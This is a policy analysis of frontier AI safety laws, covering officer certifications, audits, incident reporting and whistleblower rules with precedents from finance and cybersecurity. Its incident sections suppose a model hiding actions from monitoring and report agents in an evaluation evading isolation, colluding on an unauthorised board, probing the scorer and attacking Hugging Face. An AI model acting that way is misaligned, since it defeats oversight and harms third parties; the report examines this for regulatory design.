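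An oath seems less likely to drive away engineers than some fear, because most of them would not have to sign one. They might sign the smaller statements that an officer collects before attesting, but those would normally be internal documents. A more plausible danger is that staff would write less down. If a worrying test result could become evidence against their boss, some people would mention it only in conversation and leave it out of the report. A duty to keep complete test records would limit this, but the enacted laws don't impose one.

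A signed certification about what the company did seems worth requiring if it leaves room for exceptions and describes how the signer checked. The case for adding an oath is weaker and depends on protocols being specific enough to tell whether the company broke them.

### Three attestations for the example developer

Suppose a law makes the example developer's chief executive attest to its conduct in 2027 under penalty of perjury. The protocol contains the checkable cyber clause, which requires at least two weeks of work on prompts and tools before the company tests a model on 40 hacking tasks. The lawyers prepare three drafts:

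> The model is safe.

> We followed our protocol.

> To my knowledge, after inquiry, we followed our protocol except as listed below. I read the test records for every model we released in 2027 and questioned the heads of testing and security. Exceptions: none.

The table shows how each draft would fare on different facts, assuming that a court would consider a shortened test material.

| What happened | "The model is safe" | "We followed our protocol" | "To my knowledge, after inquiry ..." |
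|---|---|---|---|
| The company kept to its protocol, but a criminal later used the model to shut down a hospital network | Arguably false | True | True |
| Testers stopped after nine days, and the signer knew but listed no exception | Not shown to be false | False, and perjury | False, and perjury |
| Testers stopped after nine days and falsified the records that the signer read | Not shown to be false | False, but probably not perjury | True |
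| Testers stopped after nine days, and the signer never opened the records | Not shown to be false | False, and possibly perjury in California | False, and perjury, because the signer lied about the inquiry |
| Testers stopped after nine days, and the signer listed this as an exception | Not shown to be false | False, since this draft has no room for exceptions | True |

"The model is safe" is the least useful promise, though it sounds like the strongest. Breaking the protocol does not make it false, because a model can be harmless even if nobody tested it properly. Even the attack on the hospital might not prove it false, since the company could say it meant "safe enough". If a court did treat the attack as proof, a company that had done everything it promised would have made a false statement through bad luck.

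A regulator can check the statement "We followed our protocol" against records. But a company with hundreds of staff will probably depart from a detailed protocol in some small way every year. An honest signer would then have to refuse to sign, and a less honest one would learn to treat signing as a formality.

Under the third draft, the signer attests only to things that a person can find out. Its weak points are the words "inquiry" and "except as listed". If the draft did not name the records and the people, a single casual question might count as an inquiry. A broad exception, such as "staff may have departed from the protocol in minor respects", could cover almost anything. The law could prevent this by requiring the signer to give the date, clause and model for each exception.

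Even this draft depends on the quality of the protocol, because under the vague cyber clause the chief executive could truthfully swear to compliance after a year in which nobody ran any tests.

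## What signed certifications have achieved in finance and cybersecurity

No frontier AI developer has a long record of sworn or signed certification, so evidence on whether officers ask questions before they sign has to come from other fields. Chief executives and finance officers of US public companies have certified their companies' reports since 2002, and New York's banks and insurers have certified their cybersecurity since 2018.

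### What officers certify under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. Section 302, as it stands in the U.S. Code, makes the chief executive and the chief finance officer certify in every quarterly and annual report that:

- they have reviewed the report
- to their knowledge, it contains no materially false or misleading statement and fairly presents the company's finances
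- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches them, and have evaluated whether they work
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff who help to run them.

Section 906 adds a criminal penalty. Its text in the U.S. Code, *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021), requires the same two officers to attach a statement that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who signs knowing that this is untrue faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is wilful. Neither section requires an oath. Congress made knowingly signing a false certification a crime in itself, whereas an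 early version of SB 1047 relied on perjury law.

The words "to their knowledge" seem to reward officers who avoid finding things out. Boris Feldman, a defence lawyer quoted by CNN Money (2002), discussed an earlier certification order with a similar qualification. He imagined a chief executive asking "Am I better off if I know nothing?" and answered that staying ignorant would be imprudent, although the order's literal terms might justify it. Section 302 makes staying ignorant riskier, because an officer who hears nothing about a large fraud may have wrongly certified that the company's controls bring such information to senior officers.

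A finance officer cannot personally check thousands of transactions, so many companies built chains of internal sign-off. A warehouse manager confirms the stock count, a regional accountant confirms the ledger that includes it, the division head confirms the division's results, and the finance officer signs last. The rule that implements section 302 encourages these chains. It requires companies to maintain and regularly evaluate procedures for recording and processing the information in their reports, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission*, a review by Congress's audit office.

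Such a chain does not fully protect the last person to sign. In a case from about 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces section 302, objected to a chief executive's reliance on assurances from a 27-year-old executive vice president. When everyone signs because the person below has signed, the extra signatures add no checking.

### The sworn statements of 2002

About a month before Congress acted, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance officers of 947 companies, each with revenue above $1.2 billion, to swear that their latest reports were accurate. Most had until 14 August 2002. The order came before most of the Act's other rules, so researchers could study the effect of an oath almost by itself. They looked mainly at share prices, reasoning that investors would pay more for a company if the oath reassured them about its accounts.

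Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied 688 of these companies and found no significant price reaction when officers certified, or on the day after the deadline at companies whose officers had not certified. Haslem's explanation was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad" (Florida State University, 2007).

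Griffin and Lont (2003) did find a response. They measured the size of price movements in either direction and compared them with movements around the same companies' filings in earlier years. Prices moved more than usual around the SEC's order, the passage of the Act and the first certified filings. Griffin and Lont also criticised the earlier version of the study by Bhattacharya and colleagues. Its benchmark for normal price movements included the days around certification, which would partly hide any effect, and it did not control for earnings announcements on some of the same days. These are good criticisms, but bigger movements do not show that the oath reassured anyone. Griffin attributed them to uncertainty about what certification would cost.

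Two studies found gains in share prices. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) found that shares in the 42 banking groups under the order rose by 0.3% to 0.6% on the day of certification, after adjusting for market movements. Groups that certified ahead of the deadline accounted for most of the gain, and gains tended to be larger at banks whose assets were hard for outsiders to judge. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) also found positive returns on average, especially for companies under investigation and for clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed, which suggests that traders worried less about what insiders knew.

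Sworn certification may therefore help most when outsiders have little information about a company. That would be encouraging for AI, since outsiders know little about how laboratories test their models. But the evidence is thin. The 42 banks in Hirtle's study all certified within about two weeks, and she could not say whether the share-price gain would recur once certification became routine. Share prices also reflect what investors believe, not whether officers have become more honest. The order mostly covered reports that companies had already written, so it could do little to improve how they wrote them.

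### The signature and the rules that came with it

Company accounts did become more reliable after 2002 on several measures. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies of the Act and concluded that financial reporting had probably improved, but that research on whether the Act caused this was weak. The Act covered every large public company at once, which left no similar group without certification to compare them with. Several other things also changed at about the same time:

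- Congress created a board to inspect and discipline auditors.
- Independent directors took control of the relationship with the auditor.
- Section 404 made companies report on their internal controls, with an outside auditor's opinion on them.
- Stock exchanges tightened their own governance rules.

The effects of section 404 are easier to isolate, because companies with a market value below $75 million did not have to comply at first. Coates and Srinivasan describe a study by Peter Iliev, which found that in 2004 companies just above this threshold reported their profits more conservatively than those just below it. Iliev also found that small companies' share prices rose when the SEC extended their deadline, which suggests that their investors thought the rule cost more than it was worth.

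Section 302 has no comparable cut-off. Coates and Srinivasan write that the certifications "seem to have helped as well", but the studies they cite next are about executives' pay and shareholdings. The most relevant evidence may come from the Netherlands, where companies that complied with an equivalent of section 302 made fewer unusual accounting adjustments in 2004 and 2005. However, Dutch companies could explain why they hadn't complied instead of complying, so those that complied may have been better run to begin with.

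In testimony to Congress, Cunningham (2025) argued that officer certifications and board oversight should carry more regulatory weight than "audit boilerplate", and that section 404 had become a costly exercise in process. He has a point about cost, especially for small companies. The evidence on effectiveness, though, leans toward the controls and the outside check on them, because the best causal studies concern those. The signature may still matter, since someone who must sign has a reason to want good controls, but a state that copied only the signature requirement would adopt the part of the Act with weaker evidence behind it.

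The Act may also have penalised companies for disclosing weaknesses in their controls. In one study that Coates and Srinivasan review, only 32.4% of companies that had to make material corrections to their accounts had previously reported such a weakness. Another found that companies that had reported one were more likely to face class actions, SEC sanctions and changes of management after a correction than those that had not. Its explanation is that managers who had reported nothing could plausibly claim not to have known. An AI law could create the same problem if officers are sued for listing exceptions while clean statements go unexamined.

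### Few prosecutions and an acquittal

The prosecution of Richard Scrushy, founder and chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first prominent test of the criminal penalty. Scrushy had sworn under the SEC's 2002 order that the company's latest annual report was accurate. The SEC later alleged that the report overstated earnings many times over. Several of HealthSouth's former finance officers pleaded guilty, and prosecutors charged Scrushy with about three dozen offences, including one under the new certification law that carried up to 20 years in prison.

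In June 2005 the jury acquitted Scrushy of all charges. Lawyers quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* blamed the number of charges and a 37-page verdict form. They added that the certification charge, like the rest of the case, depended on whether he knew of the fraud. Jurors who believed he knew would logically have concluded that he had certified falsely. His signature proved that he had made the statement but not what he knew. In 2009 an Alabama judge, applying the lower standard of proof in a civil suit, found that Scrushy had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

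There have been convictions under section 906. Weston Smith, one of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs, pleaded guilty to a false certification among other charges. But prosecutors have seldom used the section. A law firm's post, *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used to Give Sarbanes-Oxley Teeth* (2012), drew on a Wall Street Journal report headed "Law's Big Weapon Sits Idle", published ten years after the Act. There seems to be no official count of convictions.

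Civil enforcement, which does not require proof of a knowing lie, has been rare too. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) found that the SEC almost never enforces section 302 against officers of S&P 500 companies. The authors' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also titled *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), counts fewer than two dozen actions over certifications between 2020 and 2024, although the SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 fiscal year alone. In over 20 years, the SEC has apparently brought only one case based solely on a knowingly false certification and none based solely on a careless one. It usually adds a certification claim to a fraud claim that it would have brought anyway.

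Steinberg and Steinberg's data suggest that there are few cases because the SEC chooses not to bring an easy claim, particularly against the officers of large companies. The largest AI developers would be among those companies. Cases could also be few because the threat works and officers have stopped lying, but the data fit this explanation less well. In a 2005 survey that Coates and Srinivasan cite, 33% of finance chiefs at large companies agreed that the Act had reduced fraud, and 83% agreed that it had increased investors' confidence.

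### New York's cybersecurity certification

Part 500, the cybersecurity regulation of New York's Department of Financial Services (which also houses the RAISE Act's new office), took effect in 2017 and applies to banks, insurers and other firms the department licenses. Its specific requirements include doing a risk assessment, using multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and reporting certain incidents within 72 hours.

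By 15 April each year, a firm must file a statement either certifying that it materially complied with Part 500 during the previous calendar year or acknowledging that it did not. A certification must be based on records sufficient to show compliance. An acknowledgment must identify every section the firm failed to meet, describe the failure, and either give a timetable for fixing it or confirm that it is already fixed. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign the statement, but the rule does not require an oath. The firm must keep the supporting records for five years.

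An amendment in November 2023 introduced the acknowledgement. Before that, a firm with a known gap could only certify falsely or miss the filing. The new form lets an honest signer file a true statement, much like the list of exceptions in the example developer's third draft. The change also makes it harder to plead ignorance, because a firm without records has no basis for certifying anything.

The department has penalised a number of firms for certifications that it considered false or improper. Three of its settlements are typical.

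| Firm and date | What the department found | Years wrongly certified | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential Mortgage Services, a lender, March 2021 | An employee approved an intruder's login requests on her phone. The firm did not work out whose data the intruder could see, and it had no comprehensive risk assessment. | 2019 | $1.5 million |
| National Securities Corporation, a broker that also sold insurance, April 2021 | The firm suffered four breaches, failed to report two of them, and had not put multi-factor authentication in place throughout. | 2019 | $3 million |
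| EyeMed Vision Care, a vision insurer, October 2022 | An intruder entered a mailbox that nine employees shared under one weak password. The firm lacked multi-factor authentication there and had not assessed its risks properly. | 2017 to 2020 | $4.5 million |

In these cases the department could show that a certification was wrong by establishing that the mailbox lacked multi-factor authentication, without having to argue about what anybody believed. That is a large advantage over the Scrushy prosecution, where the whole case depended on one man's knowledge, but the sanctions were milder. The firms paid, and the settlements did not fine or charge the people who signed.

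The cases give less reason to think that certification prevents security failures. EyeMed certified compliance four years in a row before the department challenged it, and all three firms had suffered a breach. The department discovered Residential Mortgage's breach in a routine examination, more than a year after it happened. The certifications gave the department an extra violation to charge but do not appear to have revealed the problems. Each penalty also covered the underlying security failures, so the amounts do not show the penalty for a false certification alone. No study seems to have examined whether Part 500's signature requirement has improved security, and settlements are a biased sample because a firm that fixed its systems to sign truthfully would not appear among them.

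### Experiments on honesty oaths

Laboratory studies can separate the effect of a promise from the effects of audits and penalties, though the best-known result in this field turned out to be unreliable. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and colleagues reported that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. In one experiment with 101 participants, 37% of those who signed at the top overstated their results on a puzzle task, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. The paper also reported a field experiment on 13,488 car insurance policies, in which customers who signed first declared about 10% more miles, apparently because they understated their driving less.

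The same researchers, joined by Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, reported in 2020 that they could not reproduce the effect, either in five variations on the experiment with 4,559 participants or in a direct repetition with 1,235. In 2021 the researchers who write the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. Data Colada later reported signs of tampering in the puzzle experiment too. A legislature therefore has no good reason to specify where on the page an officer signs.

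Some promises of honesty do work. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants played an online game in which they could earn more by evading a tax, and some first promised to be honest. Ten oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no significant effect.

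According to IESE Business School, the most effective oath named the specific behaviour, while appeals to morality or social responsibility did surprisingly little. Two of the oaths, including the most effective one, worked better when people retyped the text instead of ticking a box. Experts failed to predict which oaths would work best, so a regulator has reason to test its wording before imposing it.

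These results are consistent with the case for having an officer attest to particular tests and dates, but an online game is a poor model of how executives make decisions. The participants decided alone, for small sums, and faced no penalty for breaking their promise. A chief executive has lawyers to draft the statement and perhaps billions of dollars at stake in a launch. The experiments make it plausible that a specific promise changes some people's behaviour a little, but they cannot show whether it would change the behaviour of an executive who already intends to mislead.

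### What transfers to AI

An officer who certifies a company's accounts can rely on long-established standards. US accounting rules determine when a sale counts as revenue, and a large profession applies them. Accountants still disagree, but they start from common rules. The standards have not prevented every failure. Coates and Srinivasan note that Bear Stearns received a clean audit report on 28 January 2008 and failed on 14 March. Cybersecurity has fewer settled rules, though multi-factor authentication and encryption are familiar enough for Part 500 to require them by name.

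No such rules exist for judging catastrophic risk, so two competent teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous. The table lists statements that the example developer's officers might sign, sorted by how closely each one resembles what officers already certify.

| Statement | Closest precedent | Does the precedent transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| "Every account with access to the model's weights used multi-factor authentication throughout 2027." | Part 500 | Yes, almost unchanged |
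| "Testers worked on prompts and tools for at least two weeks, and the model then solved 17 of 40 cyber tasks." | Company accounts, which officers also certify from underlying records | Mostly, if the company keeps complete test records |
| "Our tests would have revealed a dangerous cyber capability." | Accounting estimates, such as how many loans a bank's customers will fail to repay | Only in part, since a bank can compare its estimates with later losses |
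| "The remaining catastrophic risk is acceptable." | None | No |

The third statement could still be useful if the officer had to describe the method and its limits, because a reader could then criticise the reasoning. The fourth is an opinion and has much the same weakness as the draft "The model is safe".

The chain of sign-off should work well for AI developers' factual statements. Part 500's acknowledgement would also be worth copying if the state did not sue over every gap a developer admitted. Thousands of firms file under Part 500, but a regulator would receive perhaps a dozen certifications from AI developers, so it could read every one and ask for the records behind it.

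Neither field offers much help with detecting false statements about rare disasters. Accounting frauds tend to collapse when the cash runs out, and weak security often becomes obvious when an intruder gets in. An AI developer could certify an underestimate of catastrophic risk every year for ten years without any event proving it wrong. If the estimate relied on a badly designed test, someone would have to examine the test to find out, and it is uncertain whether enough AI safety auditors can do that.

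## Checking the developer's statements: audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

If a protocol requires two weeks of testing, and testers stop on day nine but log the full two weeks, an officer who checks the log before attesting will miss the breach. So will a regulator who asks for the same log. The regulator needs evidence that the company does not control. An auditor can look for such evidence in other records, and an employee can describe what happened. Developers write their own incident reports, but victims or witnesses can often contradict them.

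### What the Illinois auditor examines

A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift away from relying only on developers' own documents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the Senate text of 19 May, sets out the audit in detail, and law firms' accounts of the signed Act agree with it on the main points.

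The audit covers compliance with "this Section", which contains the duties on the protocol, its yearly review, transparency reports, redactions, summaries of internal risk and false statements. One of those duties is to comply with the protocol, so the auditor also compares the company's conduct with its own promises. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor might therefore never check whether the company reported its incidents, although hiding one would often break the protocol as well. (Latham & Watkins and Skadden both describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act, which seems broader than the text.)

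| | What the Senate text requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety | No licence or examination |
| Independence | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and payment does not depend on the results | The developer picks the auditor and can pick another next year |
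| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | No express right to question staff or run the model |
| Security | The developer may restrict notes and copying, and require the auditor to work on its premises | No express limit on how far these restrictions go |
| Report | Whether the developer "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, internal controls, methods, conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor's signature | No definition of "substantially" or "material" |
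| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the report | No deadline for the auditor to finish |
| Retention | The developer keeps the full report while a model is deployed, plus five years | Nothing on keeping the auditor's working papers |

The limit on auditors' access could matter a good deal. In the example developer's test of biological-weapons safeguards, the outside firm counted nine attacks as successful and three that drew partial answers as failures. An Illinois auditor could read the logs and find the partial answers, but could not insist on repeating the attacks or interviewing the people who scored them.

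State officials see less than the auditor does. The developer sends them the redacted report, and the Senate text gives them access on request, but still "with redactions". Yet it also exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected the state to obtain some.

The attorney general can seek a fine from a developer that fails to have an audit. An audit that finds deviations carries no fine of its own, but the attorney general could use the signed list of deviations to start a case.

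### Following a protocol and having a good one

Illinois requires an audit of compliance, which checks whether the developer did what it promised. It does not require an assessment of adequacy, which checks whether those promises would keep the risk tolerable. The table applies both to the example developer's cyber tests, which use 40 hacking tasks.

| What the reviewer finds | Audit of compliance | Assessment of adequacy |
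|---|---|---|
| Testers worked for nine days, and the protocol requires two weeks | Deviation | A problem if more work would probably have raised the score |
| The protocol sets the threshold at 38 tasks, and the company released a model that solved 37 without extra safeguards | No deviation | Serious weakness |
| None of the 40 tasks involves industrial control systems | No deviation | Weakness, if attacks on power grids are a realistic danger |
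| The protocol promises to "consider appropriate safeguards", and managers held one meeting | No deviation | Serious weakness |

An audit of compliance, like an oath, gives developers more reason to write a vague protocol, and a clean report may make a weak protocol look better than it is. The Illinois auditor must recommend improvements where it finds deviations, but its recommendations concern the company's processes for ensuring compliance, so it could leave a threshold of 38 tasks unmentioned.

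The audit is still worth having. It would catch the testers who stopped on day nine, at least if badge records or computing logs contradicted their notes. The auditor must also assess whether the company has designated senior people to implement the duties and given them enough power to do so. Outsiders could learn from a published audit finding that the head of safety cannot delay a launch, which a protocol or transparency report would probably omit.

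### Objections to audits

Latham & Watkins expects the Act's requirements to shrink the pool of auditors considerably in the short term. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may have no audit experience or may be too close to the companies. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build expertise. But perhaps only a dozen companies will need an audit each year, so two or three competent firms might be enough.

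A market with a dozen clients makes it even harder for auditors to stay independent. An auditor that loses one client could lose a large part of its income, and every other developer will know which auditor was difficult. The ban on paying for results stops crude bribery, but the auditor still wants next year's contract. US law requires the lead audit partner on a public company's accounts to rotate, and it bars auditors from selling those clients many consulting services. The Illinois text has no express rule on either, though a court might treat a large consulting contract as a financial interest.

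The best remedy would be to have someone other than the developer choose the auditor. Illinois already charges large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the Act, so the legislature could let the state agency hire auditors with that money. The agency would need staff who can tell a good AI auditor from a bad one, which is hard, but easier than auditing the models itself.

Two California bills from 2025 proposed rules for AI auditors and certifiers. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. A register helps expose bad auditors, but training good ones would take other measures. Legal protection would give developers a strong reason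 to seek certification, but also a reason to seek it from the most lenient body.

Critics can also object that no agreed standard exists for auditing frontier safety. The Illinois text requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which mostly come from accounting. The objection is weaker against audits of compliance, because auditors can use the protocol itself as the standard. For example, they can count the days that testers worked without a theory of catastrophic risk. The objection is much stronger against assessments of whether the protocol is adequate, which have no such text to work from.

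### When a developer must report an incident

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion that one has.

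Suppose the example developer's engineers find logs on Monday that show a model hiding its actions from the monitoring system, and a safety committee confirms this ten days later. In Illinois, the report is probably due on Thursday of the first week. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the committee confirmed it, which would give it 25 days from that Monday to report it.

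The three-day deadline is less demanding because the initial report is short. Illinois asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain description, and the developer may amend the report later. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident limits these duties more than the deadlines do. Morrison Foerster set out the four kinds that Illinois recognises, which follow California's law:

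- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

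If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the example developer's model, the company would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt, when the warning would be much less useful. Legislators may have wanted to spare a small state office hundreds of trivial reports, which is sensible, but the theft of a frontier model is not trivial.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

An attack in July 2026 shows how much the definition can exclude. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI determined on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody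 had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Of the three laws, only California's was in force at the time. The table is based on the assumption that the agents ran on a frontier model and that the attack injured nobody.

| Kind of incident | Does the intrusion qualify? |
|---|---|
| Access to model weights that results in death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
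| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Almost certainly not. An autonomous cyberattack is on the statutory list, but the harm would have to reach more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | Possibly |

The case for the last row would rest on the message board. The agents got around their isolation, but a court would have to decide whether they used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI or merely used a channel that OpenAI had failed to close. The exception for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI, because it covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this one tested hacking. Hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack on a real company seems like strong evidence that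 catastrophic risk increased.

If the intrusion did qualify and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, its report was due in California by 4 August. A 72-hour rule would have required one by about 23 July. But a lawyer could reasonably advise that no report was due. A reporting law for frontier AI should clearly cover an attack by a developer's own agents on another company.

The case also shows the value of information from outside the developer, since the victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. California and Illinois both provide for members of the public to report incidents, so a victim can alert the state even if the developer believes it has no duty to report. This works only if a victim notices the incident. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, outsiders would probably have depended on OpenAI or one of its employees to tell them.

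### Which employees the laws protect

The Illinois text forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" for disclosing certain information, or using contracts or policies to prevent the disclosure. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The clause protects disclosures to the state agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's own managers or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, but not to journalists.

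Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At the example developer, the tester who knows that work stopped on day nine would qualify. The sales manager who heard the chief executive order the team to stop and the paralegal who uploaded the report probably would not. Both would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the AI law leaves intact. It would be simpler to protect anyone at the company who has reasonable cause for concern, since people outside the safety team may be the first to see managers overrule it.

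A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. It must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share each report with its officers and directors at quarterly intervals, excluding anyone the report accuses. Anonymity may offer little protection in practice. If four people ran a test and one of them reports that it was too short, their manager can quickly guess who it was.

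The main penalty clause in the Illinois Act does not list retaliation as a violation, and the Act gives employees no right of their own to sue, so a dismissed tester would have to rely on general law. California's SB 53 is stronger because it lets a court award attorney's fees to an employee who wins a retaliation case. New York's Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there rely entirely on general law.

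### The federal bill's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would add checks that none of the states requires. It has three tiers, each adding duties to those of the tier below. A developer moves to a higher tier only if it meets both financial thresholds, which also count its affiliates' money.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
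| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Protocol, yearly audit of compliance, registration, summaries of internal risk |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Licensed verifier that assesses adequacy |

The example developer is in the middle tier. It would meet the top tier's revenue test if it earned $2 billion in each of three years, but its $1.5 billion of spending is far too low for that tier.

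If the company spent the same amount but had revenue of only $300 million a year, it would escape most state duties but still count as large under the federal bill's spending test. A laboratory that raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing could stay below the $50 million line. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so the bill cannot cover models that reach dangerous capabilities with less computing power.

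The federal audit resembles the Illinois one but covers only compliance with the protocol, while the Illinois audit also covers other duties, such as the ban on false statements. But the federal auditor would have access to staff and systems as well as documents, and so could ask testers what they did. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for protocols within 180 days. These could make it unlawful for a protocol merely to promise to "consider" safeguards, which would make an audit of compliance much more useful.

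The bill drops the requirement that somebody be hurt before loss of control or theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident. The Hugging Face intrusion would therefore very likely have been reportable within 72 hours. However, the bill does not define loss of control. The final text would need to exclude minor cases, such as an agent deleting a file that its user wanted to keep, which developers should not have to report to the federal government.

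### Verifiers who judge whether safeguards are good enough

A very large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Under Secretary. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether the response is good enough.

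These rules address some of the objections to audits. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had warned the developer and recommended an adequate remedy. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to be strict that private auditors in Illinois lack. But the developer would still choose and pay its verifier. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct. Few firms might take the work without this protection, but it would remove one of the usual penalties for carelessness.

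The standard of adequacy is more doubtful. Under it, safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a developer expects $200 billion in benefits from a model that has a 5% chance of causing a disaster with $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $50 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Many people would refuse that gamble, particularly if the benefits went mostly to the company and its customers. A verifier would also have to estimate the probability of disaster, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

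If a verifier finds safeguards inadequate, the bill does not plainly oblige the developer to adopt its recommendations, though regulations might. A verifier that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use:

1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets a chance to fix the problem beforehand unless there is no time.
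2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order.
3. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison. The power to issue these orders applies to frontier developers of every size, including the example developer. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects companies from improvised bans, but it leaves the decision with one political appointee, who may come under pressure to act too readily or not at all.

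### Would the state laws survive?

Section 9 of the bill as introduced would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The text does not make clear whether "new" covers existing laws, but Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. State whistleblower protections would probably survive, since the clause covers reports by a developer and not by its employees. This matters because the bill has no whistleblower section of its own, although an earlier draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, did, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

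On 19 November, Trahan released a revised summary that replaces this clause with "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains that the federal Act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. By the end of the month she had not released the full text.

Which rules apply would depend on how courts compare the federal and state laws. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is weaker than the federal bill's 72-hour deadline, but New York's ban on false statements is stronger than the federal version. Illinois audits cover more duties than federal ones would, but give the auditor less access. If courts compared whole statutes, they would have to decide whether a broader audit outweighs a narrower definition of an incident. If they compared clause by clause, the example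 developer would have to follow a mixture of federal and state rules.

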